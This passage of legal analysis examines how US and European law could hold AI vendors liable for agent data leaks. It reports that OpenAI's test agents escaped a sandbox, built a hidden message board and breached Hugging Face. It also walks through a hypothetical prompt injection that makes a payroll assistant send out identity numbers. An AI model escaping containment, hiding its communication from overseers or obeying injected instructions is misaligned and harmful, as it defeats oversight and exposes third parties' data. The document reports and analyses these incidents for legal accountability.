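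The important difference between HTC's flaw and prompt injection is in how they can be fixed. A few lines of code would have fixed HTC's flaw, because Android identifies the app making a request and HTC's recorder could have checked that app's permissions. A language model cannot reliably identify the source of an instruction, so a vendor could fairly tell the FTC that no such fix exists for prompt injection.

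This defence covers only the hijacking, not how the data got out. In HTC, the FTC asked whether low-cost measures were readily available, so its theory did not depend on one particular repair. For the payroll assistant, a list of approved destinations was probably such a measure.

HTC's disregard of outside reports is a less exact match, because HTC had no working process for handling them, while the payroll vendor had one and used it to close the report. The vendor could say that it made a considered decision, which HTC never did. But the vendor had the report in its files, so it could not claim ignorance of the flaw, as HTC could for some of its own.

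### Mishandled warnings: Fandango, ASUS and Illuminate Education

A year after the HTC case, the FTC settled with Fandango, which sells cinema tickets. Fandango had switched off a standard check in its iPhone app, so anyone on the same public Wi-Fi network as a customer could intercept the customer's card details. A researcher reported the flaw through the company's customer service page in December 2012. Fandango's system misclassified the message as a password reset request, sent an automatic reply and marked the matter as resolved. The company fixed the app within weeks of hearing from FTC staff. The FTC charged Fandango with deception because it had told customers that their information was secure.

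ASUS, which makes internet routers, settled with the FTC in 2016. Researchers had warned it about flaws that exposed files on storage drives plugged into its routers, but ASUS was slow to correct them and to tell customers. In February 2014 hackers used the flaws to reach more than 12,900 of these drives. The FTC objected to both delays, and its order required ASUS to notify customers about updates or other ways to protect themselves. A similar requirement would matter to buyers of AI products, because Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid for security reports about their coding agents without publishing an advisory.

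The FTC's most recent major case about an ignored warning concerns Illuminate Education, which sells schools software for tracking grades, attendance and students' needs. In January 2020, a supplier warned Illuminate of numerous weaknesses in its network. In late December 2021, a hacker got in with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had not adequately fixed the weaknesses by then, and that the hacker accessed the data of 10.1 million students, including health information.

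The Federal Register notice of the settlement alleges that Illuminate stored student records in plain text, had poor controls on who could open them, and did not monitor its systems well enough to notice suspicious activity. The hacker had free access for 13 days. The FTC alleged that readily available and relatively low-cost measures would have addressed each failure.

The agency brought one unfairness charge and two deception charges. Illuminate had told the public that it protected "your data like it's our own", and had promised school districts in contracts that it would encrypt student data. It had also promised them prompt notice of any breach, but some districts, with more than 380,000 students in total, waited nearly two years to be notified.

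The FTC finalised the order in June 2026. Illuminate must run a comprehensive security programme, delete data it does not need, follow a public schedule for deleting the rest, and tell the FTC whenever it reports a breach to another government body. An independent assessor must examine the programme every two years for ten years, and the company's security chief must certify compliance every year. After public comments, the FTC also barred Illuminate from collecting or keeping personal data beyond what its services reasonably need. A similar rule could limit how many records an AI assistant can open.

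The order did not require Illuminate to pay anything. Illuminate had agreed to pay $5.1 million in a separate settlement with California, Connecticut and New York, announced in November 2025. The money went to the state governments and amounted to about 50 cents for each of the 10.1 million students, though many of them lived in other states.

Illuminate's warning covered many weaknesses, and the FTC's public account does not tie it closely to the old login that the hacker used. The warning in the payroll example is better evidence because it described the same weakness that the attacker later exploited. But the payroll vendor had six months to act, compared with almost two years for Illuminate. ASUS and Fandango had about six months or less, so the shorter time probably would not fully excuse the vendor.

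### Orders, fines and compensation

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order that has the force of law for that company. Each later violation can carry a penalty of up to $51,744, the figure the FTC gave in the Illuminate case. The maximum was $16,000 at the time of the HTC case. Because each day of a continuing violation can count separately, a company that ignored one requirement for a year could face nearly $19 million in penalties. That amount could bankrupt a small vendor but would have little effect on the largest ones.

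The FTC ordered HTC to write and release patches for millions of phones and to undergo independent assessments every other year for 20 years. It was the first time the agency had required a device maker to patch its products. A similar order could force a vendor to fix a flaw that it had declined to fix when it closed a report. But the fix would come only after an investigation, and investigations usually follow a breach, though HTC's did not. The process can also be slow. In the Illuminate case, more than four years passed between the hack and the final order.

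It has become harder for the FTC to recover money for the people affected. For about forty years it did so mainly under Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it seek injunctions in court. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this provision does not allow the agency to recover money. The commissioners accepted the ruling as correct in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee in April, and again asked Congress to change the law. Senator Maria Cantwell then reintroduced a bill to do so, according to Mondaq's *FTC Oversight Hearing*.

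The FTC still has a slower route under Section 19 of the Act. It must first complete a case before its own administrative judge, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A vendor that wrongly judged a report to be unimportant has probably not been dishonest in this sense. The FTC would have a stronger case against a vendor that told customers its assistant was safe while holding a working demonstration that it was not.

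Companies also sometimes agree to pay in a settlement. Freeman and Bowling describe the settlement with Avast, a security software maker that sold its users' browsing histories after promising to protect their privacy. Avast paid $16.5 million, and 103,152 people who filed claims shared $15.3 million, or about $148 each. But Avast had profited from selling the data, so a refund was easier to justify than it would be if a vendor's product leaked data by accident.

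The FTC can also make a company delete algorithms it built with improperly obtained data, a penalty Freeman and Bowling consider very powerful. That penalty would rarely fit a leak caused by an AI agent. The vendor of the payroll assistant did not train it on the stolen records, so deleting the model would punish the vendor without undoing the leak.

### The FTC's approach to AI in 2026

Most of the FTC's AI cases so far have been about advertising. Workado claimed that its software detected AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy, but independent testing found about 53 per cent. Air AI told small businesses that its product could replace human staff and earn them large profits. None of the AI cases that Freeman and Bowling describe concerns an agent that leaked data, and the FTC has announced none since.

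Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has also abandoned one attempt to hold an AI company responsible for what others might do with its product. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and the agency cancelled the order in December 2025. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* quotes the head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, who objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

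A vendor would certainly cite Rytr, but the case is of limited help when a prompt injection has harmed a customer. Rytr's customers were the ones who might misuse the tool, and the FTC had little evidence of actual harm. The victim of an injection is a customer using the product as intended. Rytr is more useful to a vendor whose agent has a demonstrated weakness but no known victims, as in most of the cases that researchers have published.

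In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological reasons. The announcement does not mention data security, but the statement makes a distinction that could be relevant to it. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", the false statements that models make by mistake. It attributes hallucinations to technological and resource limits, not design decisions, and does not consider them a Section 5 problem in themselves.

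A vendor could argue that obeying a hidden instruction is the same sort of limitation. That seems right for the model's behaviour. But the vendor's engineers chose which records the assistant could open and where it could send them, and those are design decisions under the FTC's distinction.

Ferguson told the Senate in April that the agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). By September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, he was emphasising that existing law covers agents. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes a speech in which Ferguson objected to talking about agents as if they were people, because doing so helps companies avoid responsibility. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks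 what to do about the tool.

This is a sensible answer to a company that blames its own model. Wyndham is the better authority for prompt injection, where a criminal gives the instruction and the dispute is over how easy the vendor made the attack.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The inquiry had started that summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency would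 need the marketing materials and privacy policies for a deception case. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These demands are not charges, and the FTC may never bring any. Most of the incidents that prompted them involved models that attacked outside companies during testing. So did the Hugging Face break-in, over which California has sued OpenAI under state law. An FTC case about the incidents behind the demands would clarify how Section 5 applies to a developer that loses control of an agent, but it might not clarify much about how the law applies to a vendor whose finished product follows malicious instructions hidden in a document.

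### The payroll example under Section 5

The FTC could pursue the vendor, the payroll firm or both. It has treated employees as consumers before, in a case with similar facts. In 2011 it settled with Ceridian, a payroll processor from which a hacker had taken the details of about 28,000 employees of its small-business customers, including their social security numbers. The hacker had exploited a flaw that let outsiders send commands to the database through Ceridian's website. Unlike prompt injection, the flaw had a known fix, and the FTC alleged that free or low-cost defences were available.

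**Injury** would be the easiest of the three parts of the unfairness test for the FTC to prove. An attacker holds the names and identity numbers of 50,000 people and can use them to open accounts or claim tax refunds in their names. The Act covers practices that are likely to cause injury as well as those that already have, so the FTC would not need to show that anyone has already suffered a loss. Injury to the 5,000 employees in the EU could count too, because Section 5 extends to foreign victims if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States.

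**Avoidability.** The Act's test is whether consumers themselves could have avoided the harm. The employees did not choose the assistant, and most had probably never heard of it. They could hardly have been paid without providing their social security numbers. The vendor would argue that the payroll firm could have left the feature switched off, but that would not show that the employees could have avoided the harm. In Illuminate's case, too, it was the schools, not the injured students, that chose the software.

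A published warning would therefore do little to make this harm avoidable. If the vendor's documentation had advised customers not to let the assistant open files from untrusted sources, the payroll firm might have read the advice, but its employees would have had no reason to and could not have acted on it anyway. The warning might help the vendor in a dispute with the payroll firm, or show that the firm was also careless.

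Warnings count for more when the user is also the person affected, as when someone runs Claude Cowork on a home computer. Even then, the user needs a practical way to follow the advice, and Anthropic's warning about sensitive files hardly provided one.

A warning may be a better defence to a deception charge. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can prevent deception about steered answers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reads this as requiring clear, conspicuous and persistent disclosures. By that standard, a note deep in the technical documentation would not cure an advertisement that called the assistant safe for payroll data. If the vendor had run that advertisement and told nobody about the report, the FTC could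 charge the vendor with deception even if no data had leaked.

**Benefits.** The FTC would ask about the benefit of letting the assistant send data to any address on the internet, not the benefit of the assistant as a whole. This weakens the vendor's best argument, which is that the assistant saves its customers time and money and that a strict rule would deprive them of that benefit. In the Wyndham comparison, $B$ is small for a payroll product because it needs to send data to few destinations, while $L$ covers 50,000 people. For a research assistant, $B$ would be much larger, and the FTC might have to argue for narrower access to private data instead.

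The FTC doesn't have to prove that the vendor knew of the flaw, since unfairness depends on the practice and its effects. Knowledge still matters because it helps show that the harm was foreseeable and rebuts the claim that the vendor had no fair notice. The vendor's reply that the report was out of scope proves that it received and answered the report, but not that anyone there understood how much data could leak.

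How strongly a researcher's report proves that the vendor knew about a flaw depends on what the researcher sent and how the vendor replied. A report that showed payroll records arriving at an outside address would leave little doubt. A vague paragraph among hundreds of automated submissions would be weaker evidence, since a vendor is entitled to some mistakes in sorting them. A reply that called the flaw a "known issue" would be stronger evidence of knowledge than one that misunderstood it.

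But misunderstanding the report is also a weak defence. Fandango did not understand the message it received, and the FTC treated its failure to deal with it as a separate security failing. The payroll vendor would have to show that its staff took the report seriously, had good reason to think the danger was small, and revisited the decision as similar attacks became public. That would be very hard to show if its policy excluded all prompt injection, whatever data it exposed.

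The case against the payroll firm is weaker, but the FTC could still ask why it gave an assistant access to the full file of identity numbers and whether it had promised employees or client companies that it would restrict that access.

If the FTC did act, the most likely result would be a settlement requiring the vendor to restrict where the assistant can send data, set up a proper process for handling reports, and pay for outside assessments over the next ten or twenty years. The 50,000 employees would probably get nothing from the settlement.

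## State consumer protection suits over AI agents

State governments can ask a court to fine a company for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do. Every US state has a law against unfair or deceptive business conduct, and many borrow their wording from Section 5. The attorney general, a state's chief lawyer, enforces these laws in the state's courts. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its law over agents that had broken into another company.

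### How California's law differs from Section 5

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, but the attorney general, some local government lawyers, and private people and organisations can all sue under the California law. The government lawyers don't have to show that anyone lost anything, while private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice.

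Because the statute covers "unlawful" practices, California plaintiffs can treat a violation of almost any other law, such as a computer crime statute, as unfair competition, an option the FTC does not have. "Unfair" is vaguer, and California courts have used several tests for it, including one that weighs the harm against the usefulness of the practice and one modelled on the FTC's three-part test. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that anyone relied on the false statement, but a private plaintiff does.

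A court can order a company to stop the practice and return money it obtained that way. If a government lawyer brings the case, the court can also impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. But nobody can recover damages under this law, so an employee who spent months dealing with identity theft would have to seek them under a different law.

Penalty amounts vary by state. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit combines consumer protection claims with claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

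### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents could use only an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages.

The fullest chronology comes from a legal nonprofit's lawsuit, which relied heavily on OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the lawsuit's account, in which the agents turned Artifactory into a hidden message board. By 26 May they had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the compromised program offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents soon built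 a new message board.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. On 10 and 11 July, they used leaked Hugging Face credentials to request access to private datasets. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of servers.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

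OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past the controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The lawsuits therefore focus mainly on what OpenAI knew beforehand, what it had told the public, and whether any of this broke California law.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Pennsylvania and other states had demanded answers from OpenAI without suing over it, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes.

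California's basic claim is that OpenAI acted unfairly by knowingly testing dangerous models without enough protection. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that it puts on its public models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

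The state's deception claim is that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it was not following its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The gap between those figures is hard to interpret, although it looks bad for OpenAI, because "loss of control" could cover anything from a brief unauthorised connection to a break-in lasting days. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so Bonta's office may not know how serious the undisclosed ones were.

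Some of the other incidents are closer to an ordinary data breach. California alleges that agents entered the systems of dozens of other organisations, and that some reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Like the employees in the payroll example, who did not choose the assistant, the people in those records had no say in OpenAI's testing.

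California's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. The government can ask a court to order the responsible party to stop the interference and remove its effects, a remedy called abatement. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses an internet-connected computer.

California courts have allowed some ambitious nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million to deal with the hazard. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful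 products. That objection may be less useful to OpenAI, which was testing models rather than selling them. OpenAI could instead argue that a series of separate intrusions does not interfere with a shared public right.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and abate the nuisance. The state also seeks restitution, the profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

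In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it has published reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. These steps may help OpenAI argue that a strict court order is unnecessary, but they do not address the allegation that it knew of the danger beforehand. The claim that every lab has the same problem may help the state, since a widely known risk is easier to foresee.

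### The nonprofit's theory of responsibility

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued the same two OpenAI entities on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. LASST also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but most of its "unlawful" claim is based on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it.

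LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The difficulty is the word "knowingly". OpenAI built the agents and set them to work, but it did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. Its best evidence is probably the restart on 7 July, two days after OpenAI took the compromised program offline.

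LASST also points to written reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". This reasoning is doubtful proof of what OpenAI knew. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but an agent is not an employee. If the law treats the agent as a tool, as the FTC's chairman prefers, OpenAI cannot blame it, but LASST also cannot easily treat its reasoning as OpenAI's knowledge. An unfairness claim avoids most of this problem because it does not require knowing access.

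LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss when an organisation was responding to a threat to its existing mission and not just preparing to sue. That ruling helps LASST, although OpenAI could argue that explaining AI incidents is LASST's normal work and not a diversion from it.

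LASST is seeking an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents, and is not asking for damages. Such an order might change little, since OpenAI could say it never knowingly accessed computers without authorisation. An order to isolate test environments and monitor their outgoing traffic would be easier to enforce. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

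On 12 November, four other nonprofits used the same state law to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A judge who is wary of setting AI policy may be more receptive to a much narrower claim about one company's security.

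Neither California's suit nor LASST's appeared to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. The plaintiffs' claims about OpenAI's knowledge or dishonesty are still allegations, and no court has decided whether the Unfair Competition Law applies to an agent that escapes from a test.

### AB 316 and the defences it leaves open

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This wording could cover the model developer, the vendor and the deployer.

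The law bars a company from arguing that the agent decided to do it, but doesn't create a new kind of liability. A plaintiff must still prove that the defendant violated some other law, and the defendant can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do what it did, though that argument becomes weaker each time a company discloses another incident.

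OpenAI made similar arguments in a Florida case over a mass shooting. It argued that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. AB 316 would not bar either argument in California.

On causation, OpenAI could point out that its agents got into Hugging Face with leaked credentials and a previously unknown flaw, so Hugging Face's own security was part of the chain of events. That might reduce OpenAI's share of the blame in a suit for damages. The argument would be weaker against an order to control its agents better, because some computers on the internet will always be badly protected.

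OpenAI could argue that AB 316 does not apply in either case, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas LASST's loss was staff time and Bonta is suing on behalf of the public. A court might well reject such a narrow reading, since it would let a company raise the autonomy defence against a state but not against the company it harmed.

AB 316 matters less in the payroll example because the vendor would have little reason to argue that its assistant acted autonomously. It would instead argue that a criminal hid instructions in a document and that the payroll firm gave the assistant access to the records. The law allows both arguments, though the closed report makes it hard to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

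### How far the claims fit the payroll example

OpenAI was running experiments on unreleased models, while the payroll vendor had sold a finished feature. OpenAI's agents attacked an unrelated third party, whereas the vendor's assistant leaked data belonging to its own customer's employees. California's allegations about missing safeguards partly concern protections that OpenAI removed for testing, but the payroll vendor may have had all its usual safeguards switched on.

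The argument about prior knowledge applies to both cases. If LASST's chronology is correct, OpenAI had seen its agents compromise Artifactory before they attacked Hugging Face. The payroll vendor had a report of the weakness that the attacker later used. OpenAI's warning was more alarming because its agents had already done something harmful, while the vendor had only a researcher's description or demonstration. But the vendor had six months to respond, compared with about six weeks between the agents first reaching the internet and the attack on Hugging Face.

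Safety promises may be a stronger basis for a claim against the payroll vendor than against OpenAI. OpenAI's assurances were largely about research that its customers never saw. A ChatGPT user might not have cared how OpenAI tested a different model, which makes it harder to argue that the assurances mattered to anyone's purchase. A payroll firm choosing an assistant would care whether the assistant could send identity numbers to strangers, so an advertisement calling it safe for payroll data would support a deception claim under state law, as it would under Section 5.

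Whether a lack of monitoring counts against the vendor depends on where the assistant runs. If it sends data from the vendor's own servers, as ChatGPT's research agent did, the vendor may be the only party that could notice 50,000 identity numbers going to an unfamiliar address. If all the data passes through the payroll firm's network, the firm shares responsibility for monitoring. The state would have a better case if the vendor, like OpenAI, found out from the victim.

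The computer crime theory fits badly because the payroll firm had given the assistant permission to read the records, and it was the attacker who knowingly abused that access. California could instead base an "unlawful" claim on its statute requiring businesses that own, license or maintain residents' personal information to protect it with reasonable security. That statute plainly covers the payroll firm. It would probably also cover the vendor if the vendor stored the records, but this is less clear if the assistant only read them on the firm's computers.

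Public nuisance would also be hard to establish, because the 50,000 employees each have an interest in their own data rather than a right they share with the general public. The claim would be more plausible if thousands of organisations used the same assistant and the vendor refused to fix it. Even then, the state would gain little from also proving a nuisance, because the Unfair Competition Law already lets a court order the vendor to change the product.

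### What counts as one violation

The $2,500 limit says little about the likely penalty until a court decides what to count. The maximum is

$$\text{penalty} \leq \$2{,}500 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of violations and $D$ is the number of defendants responsible for them. If the court in the OpenAI case counted 80 loss-of-control incidents against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted each Californian who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion.

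California's statute does not define a violation, so courts choose a unit that suits the conduct. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted the company's deceptive communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. An appeals court excluded some of those communications but upheld about $302 million in penalties. Part of that came from a separate false advertising law, which carries its own penalty of up to $2,500. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against Hyundai and Kia relies on both laws. The title page of the state's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not the false advertising law.

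The payroll vendor's possible totals under the Unfair Competition Law are just as far apart. The second row assumes the vendor made the same false promise to 400 customers in California.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to close the report | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each California customer given a false promise | 400 | $1 million |
| Each California employee whose data leaked | 10,000 | $25 million |
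| Every employee whose data leaked | 50,000 | $125 million |

Counting the California employees seems most natural for an unfairness claim, because the harm is the exposure of their data. For a deception claim, a court would more likely count the promises, so the penalty would depend on how widely the vendor advertised, not on how many records it lost. The last row is the least likely, because California would probably have to show that the vendor acted wrongfully within the state, for example by deciding there to leave the flaw unfixed.

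A judge must impose some penalty for each violation but can set it well below $2,500. The judge must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was, and how much the defendant can afford. The closed report would count against the vendor on wilfulness, particularly if the vendor had answered similar reports the same way.

Settlements can be far smaller than these maximums. Illuminate Education paid three states about 50 cents per affected student. At that rate, the vendor in the payroll example would pay $5,000 for the 10,000 Californians. Settlements aren't strictly proportional to the number of people affected, and a court order to redesign the assistant could cost much more. But a vendor that expected to pay so little would have hardly any financial reason to reopen the report.

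## Fines under European and British data protection law

The largest fine that European and British regulators can impose depends mainly on the company's turnover, so they don't have to decide what counts as one violation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018, and Britain kept almost the same text, the UK GDPR, after it left. A regulator can fine a company even if it never promised any security and its breach has not yet cost anyone money. However, the security duties apply only to controllers and processors, and a company that just supplies software may be neither.

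### Security, design and notification

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk. They have to consider the state of the art (the protection currently available), the cost of security, how and why the data is used, and how likely and serious any harm would be. This is close to the comparison in Wyndham. In a 2023 compensation case over a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it required the controller to prove that its security was adequate, whereas under Section 5 the FTC has to prove that a company's security was unfair.

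Article 25 is about design and binds only controllers. Its first paragraph requires them to build in protection when they plan how to use personal data, and to maintain it afterwards. Its second requires default settings that restrict data use and access to what is necessary for each purpose. An assistant that can open every payroll record to answer a question about one payslip would be hard to defend under the second paragraph.

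Article 5 lists general principles, including "integrity and confidentiality", which requires appropriate security. The principle adds little to what Article 32 requires, but breaching it carries a higher maximum fine, and only controllers are responsible for complying with it.

Under Article 33, a controller that learns of a breach must tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay but does not have to tell the regulator. Article 34 requires the controller to inform the people affected if the risk to them is high. Fines for late notice can be small. In an August 2026 decision about paper health records, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the country's health service €300,000 for poor security, €30,000 for failing to notify the regulator properly and €15,000 for failing to notify patients.

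Both notification duties apply only when there has been an actual breach, such as the loss or unauthorised disclosure of data. The vendor in the payroll example therefore did not have to notify anyone under these articles when it received the researcher's report, although the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate product security law, has its own reporting rules.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* describes them as an attempt to reduce legal uncertainty for companies that train AI models. The package would also require controllers to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so. Companies still have to meet the 72-hour limit until the European Parliament and the member states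 adopt the package.

Most of the data protection provisions in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. The Act did not change the general security duty, the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches or the maximum fines. It added to Article 25 for online services that children are likely to use, but this would not affect a payroll assistant.

### The two ceilings

The maximum fine is a fixed amount or a share of the corporate group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

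$$F_{\max} = \max(A,\; r \times T)$$

where $A$ is the fixed amount, $r$ the percentage and $T$ the turnover. For breaches of Articles 25 and 32 to 34, $A$ is €10 million (£8.7 million in Britain) and $r$ is 2 per cent. For breaches of Article 5, $A$ is €20 million (£17.5 million) and $r$ is 4 per cent. In the EU the percentage starts to matter once turnover passes €500 million.

Regulators then choose an amount below the ceiling. They consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, how sensitive the data were, and what the company did afterwards. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, which makes the standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. The controller can be fined even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law.

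### Meta's "View As" features

The most useful precedent for a leak arising from a product's design is a Facebook breach in September 2018. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* describes how three features combined to cause it. "View As" let users see their own page as somebody else would. A second feature invited people to post birthday greetings, and a third, added in July 2017, uploaded videos.

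If someone used all three together, the video uploader generated an access token, a code that Facebook's systems accept as proof of identity. The token belonged to the person whose view the user had borrowed and gave full access to that person's profile. An attacker could then do the same from that account. Between 14 and 28 September, attackers used scripts to get into about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads and soon removed the faulty function.

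In December 2024 the Data Protection Commission fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €251 million:

| GDPR article | What Meta did wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 25(1) | Failed to build adequate protection into the design | €130 million |
| 25(2) | Issued tokens that gave broader access than necessary | €110 million |
| 33(3) | Left required information out of its breach notice | €8 million |
| 33(5) | Kept inadequate records of the breach | €3 million |

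Nearly 96 per cent of the total fine was for design failures, and none was for a breach of Article 32. The deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, blamed a failure to include data protection "throughout the design and development cycle" (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

An AI agent connected to an inbox and a web browser can leak data in a similar way, even though each part may be harmless alone. Google first answered the report about Antigravity by saying that the product works as designed. That would be a poor reply to a charge under Article 25 that the design itself was wrong.

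Two of the findings seem to apply particularly well to AI agents. The regulator held that, apart from the token flaw, Meta had failed to use more suitable measures that were available. A vendor that cannot stop prompt injections could likewise be asked what measures it could have put around the model. The finding on default access does not depend on a bug, so a controller may be in breach before any attack if its assistant can read more than its task needs.

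The comparison is limited because Meta could remove the cause of its breach within days, which nobody can do for prompt injection. Meta was also the controller of Facebook's data, so Article 25 plainly applied to it.

The fine came more than six years after the breach. It's also uncertain how much money such fines bring in. PPC Land cites the campaign group noyb, which said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had imposed on large companies. Noyb is a persistent critic of the Irish regulator, and many of the unpaid fines were under appeal. Even so, a vendor would probably take the delay into account.

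### Capita and the ignored test results

Capita is a British outsourcing company whose services include running pension schemes for other organisations. On 22 March 2023 an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert followed within 10 minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the device, according to London Loves Business' *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breach affecting more than 6 million*. By then the attacker had taken over an administrator account and was moving through the network. The attacker copied data about more than 6.6 million people.

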